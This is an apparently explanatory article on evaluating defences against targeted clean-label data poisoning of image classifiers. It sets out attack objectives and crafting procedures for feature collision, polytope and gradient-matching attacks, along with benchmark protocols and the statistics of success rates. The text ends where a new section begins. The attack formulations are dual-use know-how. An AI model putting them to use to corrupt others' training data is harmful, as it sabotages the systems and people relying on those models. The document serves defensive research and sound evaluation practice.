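# Evaluating defences against targeted data poisoning of individual samples

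## How a targeted poisoning attack works and what a defence must achieve

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker alters some of the training examples but never touches the model. When someone else trains a model on those examples, it misbehaves in a way the attacker planned. Many poisoning attacks try to lower a model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack instead tries to make the model give a specific wrong label to one preselected input without changing its other predictions.

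Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as planes, cars, birds and cats, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular test photograph of a plane as a bird. The attacker alters 500 training photographs of birds so slightly that each still looks like a bird and keeps the label "bird". The victim then trains a network on all 50,000 training photographs in the usual way. If the attack works, the network labels that one plane "bird" but still labels other planes correctly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this plane-to-bird attack, among many others, in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*

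The plane photograph is the target, and "bird" is the poison class. The 500 bird photographs are the base images, and the altered versions are the poisons. Base images nearly always share a class, and *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) notes that attackers often choose the poison class itself. An attack succeeds only if the poisoned network assigns the target to the poison class. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule, so if the network labels the plane "ship", the attack has failed even though the label is wrong.

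Two numbers describe the attacker's limits. The poisoning rate, ρ, is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value of a poison, on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. Bounds of 8 and 16 are common. The original papers use ε for either quantity: Xu and colleagues write ε = 1% for the poisoning rate, while Schwarzschild and colleagues write ε = 8/255 for the pixel bound.

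The attack in the example is a clean-label attack, since every poison keeps its correct label. Such attacks matter because attackers often cannot control the labels. They can leave pictures on the web for a scraper to collect, but someone else will label each picture according to how it looks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an image but not its label. Some published clean-label attacks do make obvious changes, though. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced an early method in its original form, which sets no hard limit on the change to any pixel, it made a photograph of a cat unrecognisable. A comparison between attacks therefore needs the same pixel limit, ε, for all of them.

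In most of this literature, the poisons replace their base images, so the training set stays the same size and the classes stay balanced. An outsider could more plausibly add images than replace them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that replacement makes the attack easier because it also removes clean data.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

A neural network learns by lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. The attacker has a loss too, which measures how badly the network's output for the target fits the poison class. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the attacker's task as one minimisation wrapped around another. For a single target it reads:

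$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(F(x_t;\theta(\delta)),\,y_p\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here F is the network, θ its weights, x_t the target and y_p the poison class. The change to training image i is δ_i, which is zero for clean images and at most ε in any pixel of a poison. The right-hand part describes the victim's ordinary training on N images, and the left-hand part is the attacker's objective for the resulting weights.

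The attacker's loss depends on the poisons only through the trained model's final weights. To learn whether brightening one pixel in one bird image would help, the attacker would have to trace the effect of that change through every step of training, about 100,000 in the set-up of Huang and colleagues. Researchers have solved the problem directly for small models such as support vector machines and logistic regression, but the calculation is infeasible for deep networks.

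A second difficulty is that the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the random order in which the victim feeds in the images. Huang and colleagues found that poisons fitted to one network at one moment of its training do not work on a freshly initialised one. An exact solution for one training run would therefore be of little use to the attacker, who needs poisons that work on future runs.

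MetaPoison, the method of Huang and colleagues, keeps the two-level problem but looks only two training steps ahead. The attacker measures how the poisons have changed the attacker's loss after those steps and adjusts the pixels accordingly. To cope with randomness, the attacker averages this measurement over 24 networks at different stages of training, restarting each from new random weights when its training ends. Crafting 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six GPU-hours, which is manageable for one attack but burdensome for hundreds. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days to produce one poisoned dataset for ImageNet, which has over a million training images.

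### Three attacks that replace the problem with an easier one

Most evaluations rely on attacks that drop the two-level problem altogether and put a simpler objective in its place.

Feature collision is the oldest of them. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer then separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of those features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, make a poison p by solving

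$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

where f(x) gives the features of an image x, x_b is the base image, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the poison's features onto those of the target, and the second keeps its pixels close to the base image. Later versions replace the second term with the hard bound ε. To a person the result is still a bird. In feature space it lies next to the plane.

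Training has to give that point the label "bird", so the boundary between the classes rotates to include the poison, and the target beside it ends up on the same side. When Shafahi and colleagues added one poison to a training set of dog and fish photographs and retrained only the last layer, the boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. That layer had 2,048 weights and only about 1,800 pictures to fit, so it could always fit one awkward example. When they trained all the layers instead, the boundary hardly moved, because training altered the early layers until the poison's features lay among those of its own class again.

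Another weakness of feature collision is that it requires the attacker to know the function f. If the victim uses a different network, a poison that coincides with the target in the attacker's feature space may not do so in the victim's. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to get round this with the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons. The attack relies on the fact that if a linear classifier gives a set of points the same label, it gives that label to every point in the region they enclose. The target can therefore lie anywhere in that region without coinciding with a poison.

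The convex polytope method stops as soon as the target is just inside the region, which leaves it near the edge, where a small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's can put it outside again. Bullseye polytope, from Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, moves it to the middle. The attacker takes m substitute networks with feature functions f₁ to f_m, and k poisons p₁ to p_k. Writing a_i for the average of the poisons' features in network i, the attacker minimises

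$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\|a_i-f_i(x_t)\|_2^2}{\|f_i(x_t)\|_2^2}\quad\text{with}\quad a_i=\frac{1}{k}\big(f_i(p_1)+\dots+f_i(p_k)\big)$$

while keeping every poison within ε of its base image. The factor 1/k gives all the poisons equal weight, so the objective draws their average onto the target. The division by the size of the target's own features stops any one substitute network from dominating the sum. Convex polytope has to search for the weights, and that search takes most of its time: five poisons cost about 17 GPU-hours with 18 substitute networks. Fixing the weights made the attack more than ten times faster. For anyone testing defences the saving is worth more than it sounds, because a serious test needs a great many attacks. Xu and colleagues left convex polytope out of their experiments for exactly this reason.

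Gradient matching, the attack of Geiping and colleagues, deals with the training process instead of the feature space. Its starting point is the crude attack that a clean-label attacker cannot use. Someone who controlled the labels could put the plane photograph itself into the training set with the label "bird", and training would do the rest. At each step, this mislabelled photograph would push the weights in a certain direction, the gradient of its loss. The attacker cannot insert it, but can alter 500 birds so that their combined push points the same way. With P for the set of poisons, the quantity to minimise is

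$$\mathcal{B}(\delta)=1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_t;\theta),y_p\big),\ \sum_{i\in P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)\Big)$$

When the two gradients point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and B is zero. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the length of gradients varies too much during training. Gradient matching uses all layers of the network, whereas feature collision uses only the features just before the last layer. This is a large part of why gradient matching works on networks trained from scratch.

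The attacker trains one clean network, freezes it, and adjusts the poisons in 250 small steps, keeping each change within the bound ε. They repeat this from eight random starting points and keep the best set. During crafting they also apply random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons, since victims routinely do this to their training images. When Geiping and colleagues left that step out, the victim's crops and flips defeated most of the attacks.

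Geiping and colleagues offer an explanation for why poisons made on one frozen network can work on another that starts from random weights. They prove that if the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss stay aligned throughout training, and the victim's steps are small enough, each step that lowers the training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. The proof assumes lasting alignment, but the attacker enforces it at only one setting of the weights, and the victim passes through thousands of others. Measurements support this assumption. In a network trained on poisoned data, the alignment stayed positive throughout, whereas in a clean network it turned negative after the first phase, which means that ordinary training was pushing the target away from the poison class.

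When only the last layer is trained, bullseye polytope performs a kind of gradient matching without computing the gradients. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) point out in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that the layer's gradient is then proportional to the features it receives. Poisons with the target's features therefore have gradients much like the target's.

### What the attacker controls and knows

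All the attacks above are triggerless, meaning the attacker does not modify the target. Papers often treat them together with backdoor attacks, in which the attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and must later place that trigger on any input they want misclassified. A backdoor attacker therefore needs access during both training and use, but can target inputs they had not chosen in advance. Results for one kind of attack do not automatically apply to the other. For example, a defence that works by finding triggers will not detect a triggerless attack.

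How the victim trains the network matters just as much. In training from scratch, the victim initialises all weights randomly and trains the whole network on the poisoned data. In transfer learning, the victim takes a network already trained on clean data, freezes it, and trains only a new final layer. Feature collision and bullseye polytope were designed for transfer learning, where the feature space is fixed, and are much less effective against training from scratch. Gradient matching was designed for training from scratch. End-to-end fine-tuning falls between the two, since the victim starts from a pretrained network but lets every layer change. Some papers count it as transfer learning.

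Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box setting the attacker knows the victim's model, while in a black-box setting they must craft the poisons on another network and hope that the effect transfers. A white-box attacker may know the exact frozen weights if the victim uses transfer learning, but if the victim trains from scratch, they can know the architecture at most, because the final weights do not exist when the poisons are made. Definitions also vary between papers. Xu and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the clean training data, the architecture and the training scheme, whereas Geiping and colleagues use "grey box" for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the training procedure. Xu and colleagues justify assuming so much knowledge by arguing that a defender should want to know the worst case.

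### Four families of defence

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes filtering defences as methods that look for poisons in the training set and remove them before training begins. Han and colleagues classify these defences by their assumptions. Some rely on the labels of the entire training set, some make no assumptions and search for statistical outliers, and some compare all the data with a set of examples that a person has verified.

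A second family of defences changes the training procedure. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the underlying idea as limiting the influence of malicious examples on the model. Strong data augmentation and adversarial training both belong to this family. It overlaps with filtering, since Yang and colleagues, for example, discard suspected poisons during training.

Repair methods try to undo the damage to a model after training, for example by fine-tuning it on more data or pruning parts of the network. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes them as a remedy for models with backdoors.

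Voting schemes train many models on separate portions of the data and use the majority vote as the prediction. Each altered example is in only one portion, so it can change only one vote. A wide enough majority therefore gives a certificate, a proof that the prediction would stay the same if an attacker altered up to a stated number of training examples. The evidence for the other three families is mainly experimental.

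### What a defence must achieve

Han and colleagues require a defence to do three things at once. It must prevent the model from assigning the target to the poison class. It must keep clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary test data, close to what training on the original unpoisoned data would have given. It must also discard few examples.

Each demand is easy to meet alone. A defender can remove the poisons by discarding most of the training set, but the resulting model will be poor. Discarding nothing keeps accuracy and data, but the attack succeeds. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the defence sacrificed to achieve it. The third demand applies only to defences that remove data. Other defences tend to reduce accuracy or add computing time, so a fair comparison across families must measure those effects too.

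The first requirement is weaker than it looks, because the defence only has to stop the model from assigning the target to the poison class. If the model classifies the plane in the example as a ship, the defence meets this requirement even though the plane is still misclassified.

It is also the only demand that a real defender cannot check. In the setting of Han and colleagues, the defender has the possibly poisoned training set but does not know the target, the poison class, the number of poisons, the bound ε or the attack method. Testing the finished model on held-out data works well against an attack that lowers accuracy in general, because accuracy on a private set of trusted examples will drop, but it fails against a targeted attack. Misclassifying one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images changes the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and outside an experiment the target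 will probably not be among the test images.

Targeted poisoning barely changes a model's overall accuracy. In the dog-and-fish experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, test accuracy fell from 99.5% by 0.2 points on average and 0.4 at worst. The average drop amounts to about two of the 1,099 test images, and one of those may well be the target. Defences that judge each training example by its effect on overall performance are therefore ineffective, because a good poison has almost no effect on it. Geiping and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that screens luggage. A person checks the training images and finds nothing wrong, the trained system passes its validation tests, and it works properly in service until it misclassifies the attacker's own suitcase.

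To test whether a defence stops such an attack, a researcher has to choose a target and a poison class, craft the poisons, apply the defence, train the model, and check which label the model gives the target.

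## Benchmarks with randomly drawn targets

The result of a single trial depends on the chosen target and poison class, and on chance during training. A useful test therefore needs many trials, and how the researcher draws them affects the result. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a common benchmark protocol in 2021 that researchers still use. In the two 2026 papers discussed above, Xu and colleagues took their attacks from this benchmark, while Han and colleagues followed its settings and evaluation protocol but ran 20 trials per setting instead of 100.

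### The standard trial

For each trial, the researcher randomly draws a target from the test images, a poison class, and base images from that class's training images. The random seed is fixed, so every attack faces the same 100 combinations and none gets an easier set. The attacker then makes the poisons, keeping each within ε = 8/255 of its base image. For CIFAR-10, the attacker uses one trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. Finally, the researcher trains the victim on the poisoned data and checks the target's label.

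The benchmark has two versions. In the transfer-learning version, the victim's frozen layers come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The victim trains a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisons. In the white-box test, the victim uses the same frozen layers as the attacker. In the black-box test, Schwarzschild and colleagues average the results for two victims with other architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2.

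When training from scratch, the victim uses all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of which are poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues train one network of each of the three architectures on every poisoned dataset. The poisoning rate ρ is 1% in both versions, but all the poisons belong to one class and make up 10% of it.

A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The attacker may alter 250 of the images. Training from scratch on this larger dataset takes a lot of compute, so Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials of the from-scratch version.

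Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues provide files with the random draws on the benchmark's website. Anyone who wants a place on the leaderboard must put all 100 sets of poisons online, so that others can check the result without crafting the poisons again.

### What the benchmark corrected

Before 2021, each attack paper used its own test. Shafahi and colleagues ran 30 trials of feature collision, mostly with frogs as base images and planes as targets. Zhu and colleagues ran 50 trials of convex polytope, using only ships and frogs. Each team reused the same pretrained networks in all its trials. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two attacks, they did not put them under the same constraint, since convex polytope had a hard limit on pixel changes and feature collision had only a penalty on large ones.

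Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting, but with random targets and classes and a network drawn from ten pretrained ones. They then changed one part of the setting at a time. The table gives the attack success rates for the two triggerless attacks in this experiment.

| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, random draws | 92% | 88% |
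| Data augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Data augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51% | 19% or 12% |
| Perturbation bound ε = 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already the original setting) |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% |
| Victim of a different architecture (black-box) | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

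Image networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam is an alternative that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The original papers on feature collision and convex polytope both used Adam without data augmentation, the routine cropping and flipping of training images. When the victims' networks were trained with SGD and augmentation instead, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. The paper reporting these results gives the last figure as 19.09% in its main text but 12% in its appendix. Convex polytope lost most of its effectiveness on either figure, but 12% fits the stated protocol better because a rate from 100 trials has to be a whole percentage.

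Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are harder to poison. Their results support this for the convex polytope attack, but with augmentation, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time under Adam and 51% under SGD. Augmentation and the pixel rescaling they introduced at the same time seem to explain the whole drop in success rate for feature collision.

Limiting perturbations to ε = 8/255 almost stopped feature collision from working, because it depended on large visible changes, but lowered convex polytope's success rate by only 8 points. Testing on a different architecture from the one the attacker had used weakened both attacks and reduced the success rate of a third, the hidden trigger backdoor, from 69% to 2%. All three had success rates below 20% in this black-box setting.

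The flipped target simulates a problem an attacker would face outside the laboratory. Someone who wants a camera system to misclassify their car doesn't know exactly which image the camera will take. A left-to-right flip is a much smaller change than a new angle or different light, yet it cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. The victim networks were trained without flipped images, though, so a network trained with ordinary augmentation might treat the two versions more alike. Still, the result shows that success on one exact photograph doesn't guarantee success on other images of the same object.

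Using random class pairs affected the results less than the other changes did. Feature collision's success rate rose from 80% on its original pair of classes to 92% on random pairs, and convex polytope's rose from 83% to 88%, so the original choice of classes had not inflated either attack's success rate.

### Poisoning rate and number of poisons

Papers usually describe the attacker's budget by the poisoning rate alone. To test whether that is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate ρ at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 images with 500. The success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while that of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%. The ranking of the two attacks therefore reversed between the small dataset and all of CIFAR-10. The error bars for these attacks imply only about 50 trials per point, but the changes are much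 too large to be due to chance.

Each attack ran in its own original setting in that experiment. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated it in the transfer-learning benchmark, where all attacks ran under the same conditions, and again found no common trend. In a separate experiment, they kept the training set at 2,500 images and added poisons. Together, the two experiments show the separate effects of poisoning rate and poison count on white-box success rates.

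| Poisons | Training images | Poisoning rate ρ | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 1% | 22% | 33% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 1% | 14% | 2% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 4% | 59% | 38% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 93% | 49% |

With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time in the small dataset and 14% in the large one, so the number of poisons doesn't describe a budget any better than the percentage does. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the gains from a larger budget as almost always small, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 22% to 93%. The last row is an extreme case, however, because with only 250 images per class, 250 poisons would amount to the whole poison class.

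The distinction also matters when comparing datasets. Geiping and colleagues attacked ImageNet successfully with gradient matching while altering only 0.1% of the training images, a tenth of the usual rate for CIFAR-10. But 0.1% of ImageNet is over 1,000 images, more than twice the 500 poisons in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. A report of an attack should therefore give the poisoning rate, the number of poisons, and the size of the poison class.

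To estimate how many images an attacker could realistically place, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each website. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes would control 0.01% of the data. The benchmark's rate is 100 times higher, so by this measure it gives the attacker a larger share of the data than they could realistically control.

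### Results under common conditions

The benchmark covers four triggerless attacks and two backdoor attacks. The table shows their success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last four columns are for training from scratch.

| Attack | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 |
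| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 45 | 25 | 8 | 26.0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.7 |

The published average for the hidden trigger backdoor is 2.67, but its three results average 1.67. The paper's white-box rates for transfer learning are also inconsistent. Feature collision is at 16% and convex polytope at 24% in the appendix, but they are at 22% and 33% elsewhere in the paper. Bullseye polytope is at 85% in both places, so the conclusion that it is by far the strongest of the three still holds.

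An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the setting. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 85 of 100 white-box trials under transfer learning but in only 3 of 100 when the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Gradient matching was the only attack with a substantial success rate against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. A defence that stops feature collision in that setting therefore achieves nothing, because the attack fails there even without a defence.

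Very low success rates may not reflect poisoning at all. A clean network mislabels some test images, and occasionally the wrong label is the poison class. The victims in the transfer-learning benchmark reach about 80% clean accuracy. If their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2% of random trials would count as successes without any poisons. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 95% clean accuracy, the figure is about 0.6%. Xu and colleagues found that a clean model already gave the poison class in 1,135 of their 9,000 combinations of target and poison class. Their share is much higher because they deliberately included images that are hard to classify. Researchers can avoid the problem by first training on clean data and excluding targets that the resulting model already assigns to the poison class.

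Averaging over architectures hides large differences in attack success. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2, and 8% against VGG11. The average of 26% combines one victim whose architecture the attacker knew with two whose architectures the attacker didn't know. Relying on it would lead someone who trains a ResNet-18 to underestimate their risk and someone who trains a VGG11 to overestimate it. The average also depends on which networks the researcher includes, and would drop to about 22% with a second VGG-type network that behaved like the first. Separate results matter even more when testing defences, because a defence tested only on VGG11 has few successful attacks to prevent.

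The black-box figures also depend on the benchmark giving the attacker only one network. Schwarzschild and colleagues also let the attacker craft poisons on several architectures at once. With 250 poisons, this raised the black-box success rate from 17% to 69% for feature collision and from 5% to 37% for convex polytope. The low black-box rates in the main results therefore apply to an attacker with a single substitute network, not to every attacker who lacks access to the victim's model.

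On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in all 100 white-box transfer trials. When the victim trained from scratch, it succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, the reverse of their order on CIFAR-10. But each attack had only 25 from-scratch trials, so the difference is 11 successes against 8 and may be due to chance.

### How precise a success rate is

Suppose an attack has a true success rate p over all the targets, classes and training runs that a researcher might draw. The observed rate in N independent trials will differ from p by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

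$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Since p is unknown, researchers use the observed rate in its place. If 9 of 20 attacks succeed, the observed rate is 45% and the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20) = 0.111, or 11.1 percentage points. If 45 of 100 succeed, the standard error is 5.0 points. The error shrinks with the square root of N, so five times as many trials reduce it by a factor of only about 2.2, and halving it takes four times as many.

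*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the usual 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example, the interval is roughly 23% to 67% for 20 trials and 35% to 55% for 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues report ranges of only one standard error to each side, so a reader has to about double them to get a 95% interval.

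The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Assuming the two sets of trials are independent, bullseye polytope's 12-point lead over gradient matching on TinyImageNet has a standard error of nearly 14 points, so the 25 trials don't show which attack is stronger. Convex polytope's 5-point loss on its original classes has a standard error of 5 points, so it could also easily be due to chance.

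When an attack succeeds in 0 of 20 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain never to work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on such standard errors are unreliable for small samples in general. In its simulations with 100 observations, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues set p to one half in the formula whenever there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. This avoids a standard error of zero, but it produces entries such as "1% ± 5", whose range extends below zero.

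A direct calculation is more informative. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all 20 attacks fail is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

An attack that works 14% of the time would therefore fail in all 20 trials in about one of every 20 experiments, which makes 14% the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/N for N trials without a success, giving 15% for 20 trials and 3% for 100. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends the rule for rare but serious errors in automated document processing. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1%, a researcher would need 299 trials without a success.

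Han and colleagues report success rates of 0% and 5% for some attacks under a defence, without intervals. In 20 trials, these rates differ by one success, and the one-sided upper bound for the 5% rate is about 22%.

When a researcher wants a two-sided interval, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Writing p̂ for the observed rate and z for 1.96, the Wilson interval is

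$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2N}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

It never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width when there are no successes.

| Successes | Observed rate | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 points | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 4.9 points | 1% to 24% |
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 11.1 points | 26% to 66% |
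| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 points | 0% to 4% |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 2.2 points | 2% to 11% |
| 45 of 100 | 45% | 5.0 points | 36% to 55% |

### Repeated runs on the same target

All these calculations assume independent trials. A researcher who attacks one photograph of a plane 100 times, with new random weights each time, learns the success rate for that photograph quite precisely but learns little about other photographs, because whatever makes this plane easy or hard to poison affects all 100 runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls the mistake of treating such runs as independent "pseudoreplication". His example is a computer network simulation that records the delays of a million packets in one run, which gives the researcher a million measurements but only one independent observation.

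Miller's analysis of language-model tests shows how much this matters. He treats each question as having its own probability of a correct answer, and a poisoning target can take the place of a question. Let x be a target's own success rate. With n random targets and K runs on each, the squared standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

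The first term reflects differences between targets, and the second reflects chance within each target. More runs per target shrink only the second term. For illustration, Miller assumes success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the two quantities 1/12 and 1/6. A researcher who can afford 100 training runs could then divide them in these ways:

| Targets | Runs per target | True standard error | Standard error if all runs counted as independent |
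|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 7.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | 29 points | 5.0 points |

The best way to estimate an average over targets is to use a new target for every run, as the benchmark does. With 100 targets, going from one run per target to eight only lowers the standard error from 5.0 to 3.2 points, and no number of runs can take it below 2.9. If the attack on any given target either always succeeds or always fails, repeats don't reduce the error at all. Repeats are useful for measuring individual targets, which is why Xu and colleagues train eight networks for each combination of target and poison class when they attack networks trained from scratch.

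The easiest way to handle repeated runs is to calculate one success rate per target and compute the standard error from those rates, with n as the number of targets. This follows Krishnamachari's advice to summarise each independent unit by one number. Another option is Miller's formula for clustered standard errors, which adjusts for the similarity of results within each group. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the unclustered one. Neither method makes a very small experiment reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even clustered standard errors gave poor confidence intervals when there was little data.

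Trials can share a poison set or pretrained layers as well as a target. In the black-box transfer tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues try each of their 100 poison sets on two victims. The error of ±1.97 points that they give for bullseye polytope's 8.5% matches 200 independent trials. If both victims always gave the same result, the correct error would be ±2.8 points. In the white-box transfer tests, all 100 trials use the same frozen layers, so bullseye polytope's 85% was measured on only one pretrained network, and its error bar doesn't include variation between networks.

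### Comparing defended and undefended runs in pairs

An attack's success rate against a defence means little without the undefended rate from the same experiment. Gradient matching succeeded in 45 of 100 undefended trials against ResNet-18 in the benchmark, but in 15 of 20 in the tests of Han and colleagues, which used the same architecture, number of poisons and bound of 8/255. The 30-point gap is almost three standard errors, so a difference in set-up is a more likely explanation than chance. Someone who compared a defended rate from one paper with an undefended rate from the other could therefore mistake an effect of the set-up for an effect of the defence.

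Even within one experiment, a comparison is less precise if the defended and undefended runs use independent sets of trials. If the defended runs happen to draw targets that are harder to attack, the defence will look better than it is. A researcher can prevent this by using the same target, poison class, base images, poisons and random seed for both runs, and then comparing the results trial by trial. Reusing the poisons also avoids crafting them twice. The benchmark's fixed draws make such comparisons possible, but readers can't pair the trials afterwards from a table of success rates.

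Suppose that 45 of 100 attacks succeed without a defence and 35 succeed with it. If the two sets of trials are independent, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of 6.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the defence might have no effect. Now suppose that the trials are paired, and that the defence stopped 12 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 2 attacks succeeded only with the defence. Writing b for the 12 and c for the 2, the standard error of the difference is

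$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}=\frac{\sqrt{13}}{100}\approx 0.036$$

The interval now runs from 3 to 17 points, so the same success rates are now evidence that the defence works. The 86 trials that ended the same way in both conditions no longer add noise. An exact test uses only the 14 pairs that differ. If the defence had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would be 1.3%.

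Miller explains that pairing helps more when results in the two conditions are more correlated, that is, when the same targets tend to be easy in both. By his formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of results halves the variance of the difference, although his worked example wrongly gives the reduction as a third. Sharing the random seed can help further by giving both networks the same starting weights, but a filtering defence removes images, which changes the training batches and makes the runs diverge. This randomness is one reason why an attack can succeed with the defence but fail without it. Readers can see how often this happened if a paper reports b and c as well as the two success rates.

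### What an average over random targets measures

The benchmark estimates how often an attack would succeed if the attacker chose the target and poison class at random. This is a fair basis for comparing attacks, and for comparing defences too if the trials are paired. Under transfer learning, bullseye polytope succeeds 85% of the time and feature collision 22%, which is a real difference in average strength.

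Attackers, however, do not choose targets at random. An attacker who wants a particular suitcase to pass a scanner has a fixed target, and the success rate for that target may be far above or below the average. Another attacker may not care which image the model misclassifies and can look for an easy one. If a defence leaves an average success rate of 5%, this could mean that the attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on every target, or that it always succeeds on 1 target in 20 and never on the others. In the second case, the defence does not stop an attacker who can recognise the vulnerable targets. With one run per target, both cases produce the same data.

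Random draws can also miss rare weaknesses. With nine possible poison classes for each test image, CIFAR-10 has 90,000 combinations. If a defence fails on 900 of them (1%), a test with 100 random draws has a 37% chance of including none of these failures, and a test with 20 draws has an 82% chance. Xu and colleagues also object to random-target averages because security depends on the worst case, and an average mixes easy targets with hard ones. Separating them requires many runs on each target.

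## Measuring each target many times

MetaPoison (2020) gave an early sign that an attack's success depends on the particular target. Huang and colleagues attacked each of the first 20 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set, using altered frog images as poisons, and trained multiple victim networks for each plane (20 according to the paper's text, 12 according to a caption). Success rates varied widely between planes, although the two classes and the attack stayed the same.

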